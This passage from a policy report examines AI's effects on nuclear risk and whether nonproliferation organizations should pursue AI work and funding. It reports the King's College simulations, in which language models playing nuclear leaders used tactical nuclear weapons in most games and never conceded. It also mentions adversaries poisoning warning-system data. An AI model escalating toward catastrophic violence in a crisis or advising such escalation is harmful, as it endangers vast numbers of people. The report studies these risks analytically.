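Submarines are probably harder to expose than mobile missiles. Seawater blocks radar and most light, so better analysis of satellite pictures would do little to find a submarine at depth. AI could help more by analyzing underwater sound, but sensors would still have to be close enough to pick it up. But a government that wrongly thinks its submarines can be found may build more weapons or put them on higher alert, just as it would if it were right.

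The NTI study describes a broader loss of secrecy. In 1960, American war planners needed an enormous intelligence effort to locate Soviet forces. Today companies sell detailed satellite images, and phones, apps and data brokers hold information about the people who operate nuclear weapons. The study calls these traces "digital exhaust." Russia blamed its soldiers' phone use for a Ukrainian missile strike that killed 89 of them on New Year's Day 2023. An adversary could similarly use personal data to find, harass or blackmail missile crews. One expert imagined a "digital decimation" attack, prepared over years, that would disable at least a tenth of a country's retaliatory capability when activated.

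Conventional attacks could also threaten nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks at five Russian air bases and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. Kimball says that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its war with Pakistan the same year, and he fears that autonomous weapons could provoke nuclear retaliation by making similar attacks. Neither case shows that AI was decisive. Bombers parked at known bases are easy to find, and Ukraine's attack owed much to the trucks that brought the drones close. A nuclear organization would have good reason to study these attacks even if it had no AI program.

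### Deception and proliferation

An adversary could also try to mislead leaders by faking a video of a trusted official, flooding social media with false reports or tampering with a warning system's training data. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, many experts, including former military officials, fear that false data could "poison" nuclear decision-making and lead to a hasty launch.

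Deception could convince a president that an attack was under way or make the president doubt a real warning. The RAND researcher Edward Geist, whose work the NTI study discusses, expects that planting false data in an adversary's systems will become easier than detecting it. If he is right, leaders may learn to distrust everything on their screens. That distrust could help by encouraging them to wait during a false alarm, but it could also make them ignore a sincere message from an adversary trying to back down.

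AI might also help more states or terrorists acquire nuclear weapons. The hardest step is usually getting enough weapons-usable material. Several of NTI's interviewees worried that AI and advanced manufacturing could make it easier to produce this material secretly, by making specialist knowledge more accessible and helping researchers avoid dead ends. They also stressed that a nuclear weapons enterprise is difficult to create and maintain. Besides knowledge, a program needs equipment, materials, money and skilled workers, all of which inspectors and intelligence agencies can look for. AI can help them search, and it can assist arms control directly, as in Morić and Korda's proposal to use it to count missiles and bombers from satellites.

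### What governments have promised

Section 1638 of the U.S. defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to Singer. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both commitments concern the final decision more than the information that leads to it. A president who approved a strike because of a mistaken AI assessment could still have complied with the Biden-Xi statement.

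The United Nations General Assembly went further in resolution 80/23 of December 1, 2025. According to the United Nations, the resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

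A government could cast such a vote and still accept human control over launch. It might reject outside scrutiny of its command systems, or dislike a text that looks forward to eliminating its arsenal. Assembly resolutions don't bind states, but this one put AI in nuclear command systems on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next session (text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

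China and the United States have since returned to the topic. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

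The understanding between Trump and Xi covers more than nuclear weapons, but keeping humans "involved" may be a weaker commitment than keeping them "in control." The account comes from one American official, who didn't mention nuclear weapons specifically. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

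Outside organizations could help fill in the details. Kimball wants a formal commitment from the major nuclear powers, and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards with AI in mind. Perry World House thinks there may be more room for agreement on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field, and has started a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might accept. If so, a nuclear organization might achieve more by working on these issues than on a successor to New START while the major powers refuse to negotiate one. But so far states have agreed mostly to general principles, which are much easier to accept than limits on weapons.

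### The King's College simulations

In the best-known experiment on AI and nuclear war, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The crises included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

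On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced its planned action. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the choice could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that made the action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

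The 95 percent figure that made headlines is the share of games in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. It is not the share of decisions or the share of games that reached all-out nuclear war. The one game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

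| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Models reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

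GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Still, the result suggests that a model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure may behave differently in a crisis, which matters for anyone considering one for decision support.

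The experiment is much weaker evidence of how governments would behave. Payne himself writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions." Unlike the models, a real president would have advisers, allies and a population at risk. The rules also rewarded aggression, because the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Models could learn from earlier turns that escalation worked. Some instructions said that an opportunity might not come again and described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

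No humans played the same game, so we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the rules. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. That makes it less likely that the rules of his game explain all of the escalation. But 21 games are too few for precise comparisons, and newer models have replaced all three he tested. Payne expected this and called for larger tournaments to track whether the behavior persists across model generations.

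### Singer's objection and the replies to it

Singer uses the King's College study as his main example of research on the wrong danger. He gives several reasons why leaders won't hand nuclear decisions to AI. Adversaries could manipulate a system's inputs, and there is no data from real nuclear wars to train it on. A democratic leader who proposed it would face a public outcry, while authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, launch authority rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party.

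He also thinks militaries have little need for AI in nuclear operations. They want it for finding and striking moving targets, as American and Israeli forces did thousands of times in Iran, while nuclear weapons are mostly meant for large targets chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence of China's general priorities, but a military would be unlikely to publish a request for its most secret nuclear software.

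Singer would rather study three ways in which AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war. The first is arms racing. China has deterred the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads, but leaders may believe that even a small lead in AI would be decisive and permanent, so they may fear falling behind in AI more. The second is miscalculation. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is hard to measure a rival's AI or predict how it will perform in battle. Singer compares this uncertainty to the imaginary "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War. The third is speed, especially the shorter warning that maneuvering missiles would give.

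Many people working on AI and nuclear weapons could accept most of this. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, said at an Arms Control Association event in September that the most consequential risks may not come from giving AI direct authority over nuclear weapons. He is more concerned that AI will change what commanders believe and speed up their decisions. He also thinks AI in conventional systems could shape nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear command structure. NTI's study likewise focuses on how adversaries could use technology against nuclear forces, not on how AI might come to control them.

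These examples weaken Singer's claim that the field is fixated on machines launching weapons. He lists funders and says there are scores of projects, but doesn't say how many study delegated launch and how many study decision support, deception or speed. He may be right about media coverage and some academic simulations but wrong about much of the work at nuclear organizations.

His argument that political leaders would never blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgment also leaves a gap, because decision support could shape that judgment. Leaders may not know which parts of a briefing came from software, and even an extremely self-confident president can rely on a false report.

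Full delegation may be less unthinkable than Singer suggests. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier experiments, as Payne describes them, suggest that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might find that attractive. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, to retaliate after such a strike, although it reportedly left the final step to officers in a bunker. Perimeter suggests that states will consider substantial automation when they feel vulnerable enough, but may still want a person to take the final step.

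Singer's essay is therefore a poor argument for nuclear organizations to ignore AI. He says AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, and all three of the subjects he prefers would count as AI-nuclear work. He disagrees with some of the field about which AI dangers deserve study, but that disagreement doesn't settle how much effort nuclear organizations should devote to them.

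## The case that expansion keeps these organizations funded and relevant

Defenders of broader programs point out that a nonproliferation organization can't preserve nuclear expertise if it runs out of money. History gives this concern some support, since donors have been leaving the nuclear field on and off since the Cold War ended. Joan Rohlfing, as president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), called the field "small, fragile and declining" even before the MacArthur Foundation, one of its largest funders, announced in 2021 that it would leave. If AI attracts donors who have no interest in warheads, an AI program may help an organization pay nuclear analysts it would otherwise lay off.

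An AI grant can help fund nuclear work even if the donor forbids spending it on that work. Suppose a think tank spends $500,000 a year on rent, accounting and management, all from core support, which it may spend as it likes. It wins a $1 million AI grant that allows $150,000 for overheads. If the new program adds only $50,000 to those costs, the other $100,000 frees the same amount of core support, which might keep a junior nuclear analyst employed. If the program adds $200,000, the think tank has to cover the $50,000 shortfall with core support that could have funded nuclear work.

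Universities have found ways to use restricted money flexibly. In 2002 MacArthur offered to pay for the first years of academic posts for scientists working on security policy if the universities would fund the posts afterward. Matthew Evangelista writes in *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States* (2025) that many recipients used the money for positions they already had, although his own university, Cornell, created a new one.

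The other half of the argument is that expansion helps these organizations get heard. Gross thinks experts survive when they attach their knowledge to something decision-makers already worry about. An official who agrees to a meeting on AI in early warning might stay to talk about warhead limits, and might take the analyst's call in a crisis. How often this happens is unknown. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Matthew Bunn* (2023), the Harvard nuclear security expert says that influence in Congress depends on building relationships over time, so that staff come to see an analyst as helpful and well informed. He built his own by advising on nuclear budgets. An AI specialist's contacts would help nuclear colleagues only if the specialist introduced them and the official was interested.

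### Arms control scholars after the Cold War

Gross cites as a precedent the arms control scholars who turned to nonproliferation in the 1990s. He argues that they stayed funded through the 2000s while the broader field shrank, but he gives no figures and names no scholars.

The decline in private funding, at least, is well documented. In the 1980s, the MacArthur Foundation gave $133 million to 655 recipients during the seven years that Ruth Adams ran its peace and security program. Evangelista writes that private support for university research on security had greatly diminished by the early 1990s. The Ford Foundation, which had helped create the leading university centers, shifted its focus to domestic social justice and education. MacArthur kept making security grants but also began funding work on migration, refugees and sustainability.

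Scholars who moved to nonproliferation still did nuclear work, some of it important. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, credits experts at Harvard, Stanford and Brookings with the plan for dealing with loose nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union dissolved (Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*). Joseph Cirincione left his job in Congress in 1993 to work at Stimson on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members made permanent in 1995.

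The move did less for expertise on war between the major powers. Bunn says that after the Soviet collapse, serious foreign policy people ignored nuclear experts, and that anyone who did worry about nuclear weapons worried about "rogue states" and terrorists. He thinks governments then made decisions such as NATO expansion with little thought for the risk of nuclear war. So the scholars may have kept their jobs by following officials' attention away from the danger that has now returned. If they had refused, they might have lost their jobs and changed nothing.

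When Daryl Kimball took over the Arms Control Association in September 2001, people were telling him to rename it the Non-Proliferation Association because the Bush administration had no interest in arms control. He declined. At about the same time, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, then the field's biggest funder, decided to dissolve, which would eliminate a third of the association's budget within a year. According to the Wilson Center's *Interview with Daryl Kimball* (2023), the association still had 13 employees two decades later, within its usual range of 12 to 15, and worked only on arms control and related issues.

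This is a useful counterexample to the claim that nuclear organizations must broaden to survive, but it is a single case, and other nuclear donors were still around to help. The association has since started its own AI project, though it is limited to nuclear operations.

### The turn to nuclear terrorism

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, nuclear specialists could also tie their work to concerns about terrorism. Keeping highly enriched uranium and plutonium away from terrorists, previously a technical subject with few experts, became a priority for presidents.

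Bunn's career shows what a specialist could gain from moving into a new area. He had worked on missile defense and edited *Arms Control Today* before he turned to nuclear materials, the part of the field he knew least about. A deputy secretary of energy later estimated that the government was spending about $500 million a year because of his suggestions, though Bunn thinks that was an overstatement even then. He also says the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee once heard him on the radio and told his staff to add $15 million to a nuclear security program.

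The results were worse when groups moved into a subject they knew little about. According to Bunn, President Obama's Nuclear Security Summits attracted disarmament organizations that knew almost nothing about how guards and engineers protect nuclear facilities. Many of these groups regarded the agenda as a distraction from disarmament. Bunn answers that the world has several nuclear risks and somebody has to work on each, and that these groups overestimated how much disarmament was politically possible. He is defending his own specialty, but two decades of work on terrorism did not stop Harvard's Belfer Center, where he works, from returning to older nuclear questions. It now leads an international research network on nuclear deterrence.

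Kimball is less happy with the outcome. He says that after the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, the surviving groups' interests spread to terrorism, the security of nuclear materials, and war and peace in general. This made it harder to unite the groups behind a specific objective, and he considers the need for such unity the main lesson of the movement's successes in the 1980s and 1990s. If an analyst moved from the arms race to terrorism, the total amount of nuclear work could stay the same while the campaign for arms control weakened.

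The shifts to nonproliferation and nuclear terrorism are fairly good precedents for AI-nuclear work, since the scholars kept using and updating their knowledge of nuclear weapons. These shifts provide little evidence about stand-alone AI work. Organizations that added subjects with no necessary connection to nuclear weapons are better comparisons for that.

### Climate, biology, energy and science policy

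In 2007, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists began to consider climate change when setting its Doomsday Clock. Its nuclear coverage clearly survived. Its most-read article of 2024 was a historian's piece on how many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which drew 385,000 views, or about one in 18 of the year's total. The Bulletin first published that article in 2020, so its popularity shows continuing demand for nuclear writing but not much about how many nuclear articles the editors now commission. Climate readers may also discover the nuclear coverage, or they may leave after reading one climate article.

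An organization that broadens its work to make up for losing one donor may come to rely on others who also leave. Foundations pledged the Bulletin $4.2 million in fiscal 2022, including large multi-year grants for work on biological risk and for general capacity. New foundation support was only $204,000 in 2023 and $418,000 in 2024. The drop was less severe than it looks, because accounting rules record a multi-year pledge in the year the donor makes it, and the Bulletin was still spending the earlier money. But it told its supporters that it would have to replace those grants soon.

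NTI is a different case because biological threats were part of its agenda from its early years, and its biosecurity division grew out of that agenda. NTI has also remained one of the most active nuclear organizations. Outsiders can't tell whether its biosecurity donors would have given it anything for nuclear work.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI's) move into nuclear energy could conflict with its nonproliferation work. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, and Isabelle Boemeke, an advocate of nuclear power, gave $5 million to a partnership of NTI and two energy groups, and offered another $5 million to match other donations. The partners want the world to add at least 50 gigawatts of nuclear power a year by the 2030s, about ten times the current rate, according to NTI's *Major philanthropic gift establishes Nuclear Scaling Initiative*. More reactors could mean more countries with nuclear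 skills and a reason to want enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. The project aims to make nonproliferation and security essential criteria for the expansion, and if governments are going to build the reactors anyway, it is better to involve safeguards experts early. The program could easily increase the number of nuclear specialists at NTI. But an organization raising money to spread nuclear power may be slower to object when a particular sale looks dangerous.

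The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has broadened the most, from arms control into general science policy. When Bunn was looking for his first job in the 1980s, he could think of only two nongovernmental organizations that focused on arms control and cared about its technical side, and FAS was one of them. FAS no longer fits that description, but its Nuclear Information Project survived the change, along with the core of its nuclear expertise. Determining whether that expertise grew or shrank would require FAS's nuclear staff numbers from before and after the change, and some idea of what donors would have given a narrower organization.

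Some smaller efforts have given up a separate nuclear identity. N Square, which brought outsiders into work on nuclear risk, focused on nuclear weapons for its first ten years. Its managing director told Kantor (2023), in *Interview with Erika Gregory (N Square)*, that N Square was merging with a broader project called Horizon 2045 and taking that name. We can't tell from the change of name whether the nuclear work continued there with more money or faded away.

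### Survivorship bias

All of these organizations still exist or have a successor, which makes broadening look safer than it may be. Suppose 20 nuclear groups broadened in 1992 and ten later closed. Someone studying the field today would find only the ten that survived and might conclude that the strategy succeeded. The same bias can favor narrow groups, since it is easier to interview the Arms Control Association than a narrow group that closed in 1993.

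Many of the recollections in this section come from a project that published more than 40 interviews with people in the field. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025) explains that the researchers drew up an initial list of about 50 candidates with help from a conference of scholars. The list was unlikely to include people who left nuclear work when their organization folded.

Two older surveys come closer to a before-and-after comparison. *American Peace Movement Organizations* (Colwell and Bond, 1994) reports that more than 400 American peace groups replied to a survey in 1988, and almost 250 of them replied to a follow-up in 1992. In 1988, eliminating nuclear weapons was among the three goals that groups most often named as most important. By 1992 it had fallen out of the top three among both larger and smaller groups, while environmental goals had risen.

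The average goals could have changed even if no surviving group abandoned nuclear weapons to stay alive, because the groups devoted to those weapons may have been the ones that closed or stopped answering their mail. Median spending among the larger groups rose from $85,000 to $110,700, but inflation accounts for more than half of that increase, and the disappearance of poorer groups could explain some of the rest. Among the smaller groups, median spending fell from $6,250 to $2,800.

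King and Soule (2008), in *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, studied protest organizations in the peace, women's and environmental movements. They found that groups with more specialized goals and tactics were less likely to survive, unless a few organizations dominated the movement. This is probably the best general evidence that expansion helps organizations survive. They also found that competition pushed organizations to specialize, presumably to distinguish themselves from rivals, so a group short of money might narrow its work and become more fragile.

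Think tanks depend on a few large grants and differ from protest groups in other ways, so the effect may not be the same size for them. More fundamentally, King and Soule measured whether organizations survived, but this report is about whether their nuclear work survives. A disarmament group that became an environmental charity would count as a survivor in their study.

### Following the money

Critics of expansion worry about this outcome. Organization scholars use the term "resource dependence" for organizations' tendency to adapt to whoever controls something they need, usually money. The pressure to adapt is greatest when one donor provides a large share of the budget and would be hard to replace. It can lead to mission drift, in which an organization's activities move away from its purpose, often without anyone deciding they should. For example, a director might add a project because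 a donor is interested and hire people for it, who then want to do more of the same work.

Kimball describes a similar pattern at the Union of Concerned Scientists, Physicians for Social Responsibility and Women's Action for New Directions. As their memberships shrank, so did their budgets and staff, and they sought support for advocacy on other issues. They then had staff who were more interested in those issues. Kimball sees nothing wrong with that, since the causes were good, but it left the nuclear field more dependent on a handful of foundations.

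Research on other nonprofits partly supports the worry. Turpin and Shier's *Understanding Government-Nonprofit Funding Agreements in Human Service Organizations Using Resource Dependence Theory* found that government grants often come with many conditions on how nonprofits may use the money. Any donor would expect such control over the funded project, and it doesn't show whether the rest of the organization changes. Bullock's doctoral dissertation, *Mission drift and the effectiveness of resource dependence theory*, suggests that, contrary to earlier findings, earning commercial revenue may not cause mission drift. Outside money may therefore be less corrupting than critics assume, though a charity with many paying customers has more freedom than one with a single large donor.

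The most relevant study, *No such thing as a free donation?*, concerns nuclear policy itself. It examined the funding of 45 of the world's top think tanks and used interviews to study its effects. Effectively all of them took money from nuclear weapons contractors or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and the study concluded that this had real effects on intellectual freedom. Organizations can turn such money down. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported that the Arms Control Association and FAS had accepted nothing from nuclear weapons producers in the previous year.

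AI donors could have a similar influence without giving instructions. An organization whose AI program depends on a foundation alarmed about AI would find it awkward to publish a finding that AI adds little to nuclear risk. Nuclear donors can create the same incentive. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* gives "particular focus" to the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons in its grants on how new capabilities affect stability. An applicant whose best idea concerns missile defense has some reason to add AI to the proposal, although the fund also supports research on arms control after New START and other subjects unrelated to AI.

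Some donors may want existing nuclear experts to work on other risks. *Research project idea*, a post written for people in the effective altruism movement, raised this option after foundations began leaving the nuclear field. The movement tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, and the post suggested the possibility of paying established nuclear organizations and experts to work on AI or biosecurity instead, citing the substantial overlap in expertise. Such a grant pays for the time of people who already know arms control, so it is much more likely to dilute the nuclear mission than one that pays for new hires.

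### Nuclear donors had agendas too

Nuclear organizations were never free to follow their own judgment, however. Cirincione later became president of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that supports work against nuclear weapons, and increased its annual grants from about $2 million to a peak of $8 million. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Joseph Cirincione* (2023), he says that Ploughshares organized its grantees into campaigns for New START and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, coordinated their tactics and messages, and held them accountable for their effect on policy. He considers this the fund's main contribution because the groups achieved together what none could have alone.

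MacArthur was less welcome when it chose the direction of the research. In 2015 the scholars Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher applied for money to continue a project on eliminating nuclear weapons. Evangelista writes that the foundation's staff told them to change their focus from disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers."

A single employee's views could determine whether a foundation kept its nuclear grants. Chris Wing joined the Ford Foundation in 1995 to run a program that was not specifically about nuclear weapons, when some influential people thought nuclear issues were becoming less important. She had studied American and Soviet nuclear doctrine, didn't believe the danger had gone away, and kept the nuclear grants, as she recalls in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Chris Wing* (2023). Ford had left the nuclear field by 2005.

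These examples are a good answer to the claim that AI donors are corrupting a previously independent field, but a weaker one to the charge of dilution. An analyst whom Ploughshares moved from one treaty to another was still a nuclear specialist, while a donor paying for stand-alone AI work can move the same person out of nuclear work altogether.

AI money may also prove temporary. Onderco attributes the departures of the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations to a lack of measurable progress toward their policy goals, and AI donors could lose patience for the same reason. Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance* recounts that many nuclear organizations turned to governments for money after the big foundations began to withdraw, but public funds then diminished too.

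### Limiting a donor's influence

Core support is the obvious protection because it lets an organization keep a verification specialist employed while no donor is interested in verification. Nuclear donors have sometimes moved away from such support. Evangelista says that MacArthur's $100 million "Big Bet" on nuclear challenges, which ran from 2015 to 2020, replaced an approach built on many small research grants and institutional support for university programs. Krepon complains that the foundation bet on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons, found that the problem persisted, and left.

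An endowment protects an organization better, but only if it is large enough. In 1978 Ford gave Cornell's Peace Studies Program $500,000 toward a permanent endowment. Cornell agreed to add $250,000 and to give the program another $30,000 a year, rising over time. According to Evangelista, Cornell never made the annual payments, and nobody at Ford enforced the promise. The program still exists under another name. So does the Harvard center that Ford endowed in the same period, which later received a second endowment from the Belfer family and is now called the Belfer Center.

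Most think tanks can't expect an endowment, but they can avoid relying on one donor. If the W. Alton Jones Foundation had provided a tenth of the Arms Control Association's budget instead of a third, the foundation's closure would have been a minor problem. Having several donors helps less when they all change priorities together. Five foundations that all began funding AI work in 2024 and stopped in 2029 would be little safer than one.

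An organization can also keep its AI and nuclear programs apart, with separate staff and budgets. *The Swaying Power of Business*, a study of corporate foundations, offers some support for this approach. When foundations kept their activities separate, changes in the parent company's business were less closely associated with changes in their core activities than with changes in their other activities. This association doesn't prove that separation protected the mission, and a think tank has more freedom than a company's own foundation. Separation also weakens the survival argument. The programs can still share rent, but nuclear analysts who rarely work with their AI colleagues will have fewer chances to meet the officials and donors whom the AI work was supposed to attract.

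## Whether AI money adds to nuclear funding or replaces it

Whether an AI grant adds to nuclear funding or replaces it depends on what the donor would otherwise have done with the money. Several of the biggest nuclear donors left the field before most AI programs existed, and their departure helps explain why nuclear organizations sought AI money. Critics of AI programs can cite the fall in nuclear grants and the rise in AI grants, but both could have happened even if no donor had moved money from nuclear work to AI.

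### Donors left before the AI programs began

Foundations began to withdraw from international security in the 1980s. Andreas Persbo and Conor Seyle, writing for Open Nuclear Network, cite a count by Mitchel Wallerstein, then a vice president of the MacArthur Foundation. He found 75 foundations making grants in the field in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The count covers more than nuclear weapons and measures donors instead of dollars, so it doesn't show how far nuclear funding fell. But the number of donors dropped by two-thirds in a decade when no nuclear think tank had an AI program. Some funders thought arms control had stalled, and security programs were shifting their focus to terrorism and civil wars. Wallerstein also said that many analysts doubted private money had done much to end the Cold War.

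Two more foundations left nuclear funding around 2014, according to *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a review that the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving wrote in about 2015, when it was called Open Philanthropy. The Hewlett Foundation was winding down a short-term nuclear initiative it had begun in 2008, and the Sloan Foundation had already left. In 2012, Hewlett was giving an estimated $4 million a year and Sloan an estimated $2.9 million, together over a fifth of the $31 million a year that consultants estimated for the whole field.

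MacArthur's exit was a bigger loss. In 2020 outside evaluators reviewed its $100 million program to eliminate stockpiles of weapons-usable material, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. They found that grantees had developed credible policy proposals and helped keep talks between countries open. But they saw no way for the grants to lead to a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025 or an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. MacArthur then ended the program earlier than planned and put $30 million into a final three-year round of grants.

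MacArthur's exit from nuclear funding happened in stages, so writers date it anywhere from 2020 to 2024. MacArthur made the decision in late 2020 and announced the final program in early 2021, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. It made its last nuclear grants in 2022 and expected the projects to finish in 2024, the foundation told applicants.

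MacArthur didn't mention AI when it explained its decision. Foundations may not publish all their reasons, but MacArthur made the decision about two years before ChatGPT turned AI into a popular cause. The popular related subject in its final program was climate change. The foundation gave five organizations $3.1 million to work on the security problems of expanding nuclear power as a climate solution.

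Another $12.8 million went to ten core organizations as flexible support while they looked for other donors. By July 2024 nearly half had found at least some replacement money, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Most of the ten still worried about keeping up their usual work. A few grantees also told the evaluators that women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to leave. They attributed this to limited funding and poor working conditions, which had little to do with AI.

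### How much money is left

Gross puts philanthropic funding for reducing nuclear risk at $40 million to $50 million a year and says MacArthur had provided roughly 30 percent of it. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), Alexandra Toma, who had led the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of donors, estimates the total at $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million, or 32 percent. These figures are close enough that they may come from the same data.

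Gross presents his total as current, but it matches funding levels from before MacArthur left. Without MacArthur's share, Gross's total would be $28 million to $35 million, and Toma's would be $32 million.

In June 2022, Toma nevertheless expected a gap of only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million a year to nuclear work. That money was supposed to come from a charity called the Future Fund, which collapsed that November along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Longview had only about $500,000 to give to nuclear policy in 2023, so the gap was probably close to the full $15 million, at least at first.

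MacArthur's contribution is also less certain than a single percentage suggests. Longley (2020), in *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders*, says MacArthur gave around $20 million a year from 2015. Spread over the six calendar years from 2015 through 2020, MacArthur's $100 million averages $16.7 million a year, much closer to Toma's figure. Dividing Longley's $20 million by Toma's $47 million would give MacArthur a share of 43 percent.

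Most of the data come from Candid, an organization that tracks charitable giving. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group publish an annual index and an online map of grants. Candid's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019) gives the total for 2017, and Longley reports the total for 2018. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists the map's totals as of about 2022.

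| Year | Nuclear grants in the index | Nuclear grants in the map |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $48.1 million | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $37 million | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | – | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | – | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | – | $27.2 million |

One count shows funding rising between 2017 and 2018, and the other shows it falling. They differ partly because the index includes foundations and public charities, while the map can also include US government grants, according to Candid. Foundations also report their grants late, so the map probably picked up 2017 and 2018 grants that the index had missed, and the map's totals for 2020 and 2021 were probably still incomplete. The fall after 2018 may therefore be smaller than it looks.

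Multi-year grants can also distort the annual totals, as they did for the Bulletin, if the database records the whole award in the first year. A database that includes both foundations and charities may also count some money twice. Hewlett was a major donor to the Ploughshares Fund, which makes its own grants, so the database could count the same dollar when Hewlett gave it and again when Ploughshares passed it on.

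The index's total for all peace and security grants fell from $435 million in 2017 to about $240 million in 2018. The database probably captured fewer grants in 2018, though giving could have dropped that much. If grants are missing, they also explain some of the apparent fall in nuclear funding that year.

Percentages are even less reliable. In the 2017 index, nuclear issues received 11 percent of peace and security money. *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger*, a 2022 opinion piece in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, puts their share for 2021 at less than 1 percent, citing the map. If the $27.2 million in the table is right, the map's total for 2021 must have been more than $2.7 billion, over six times the index's total for 2017. The comparison probably mixes private grants with something much larger, such as government aid, so it doesn't show that nuclear work lost nine-tenths of its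 share.

Even a single foundation's nuclear funding total depends on which programs are counted. Longley reports that Carnegie Corporation of New York had invested about $250 million in reducing nuclear risk over four decades. Five years later, the foundation reported a total of just over $160 million since 1983. The larger figure covers work from several of its programs, and the smaller one only its nuclear security program.

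Coefficient Giving left the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) out of the $31 million estimate because most of NTI's money has not come from foundations. NTI's 2015 budget was $17 million to $18 million, about 90 percent of it for nuclear work, so including NTI would have raised the field's total by about half.

Foundations probably gave the nuclear field $40 million to $50 million in a typical year before MacArthur left, and about $30 million just afterward. The later amount is similar to the estimate for 2010–2012, but inflation had reduced its purchasing power by about a quarter.

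### When an AI donor pays a nuclear organization

The clearest example of additional money is the Future of Life Institute's support for the February 2026 roundtable at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). If FAS had refused the money, the institute would probably have given it to another AI project.

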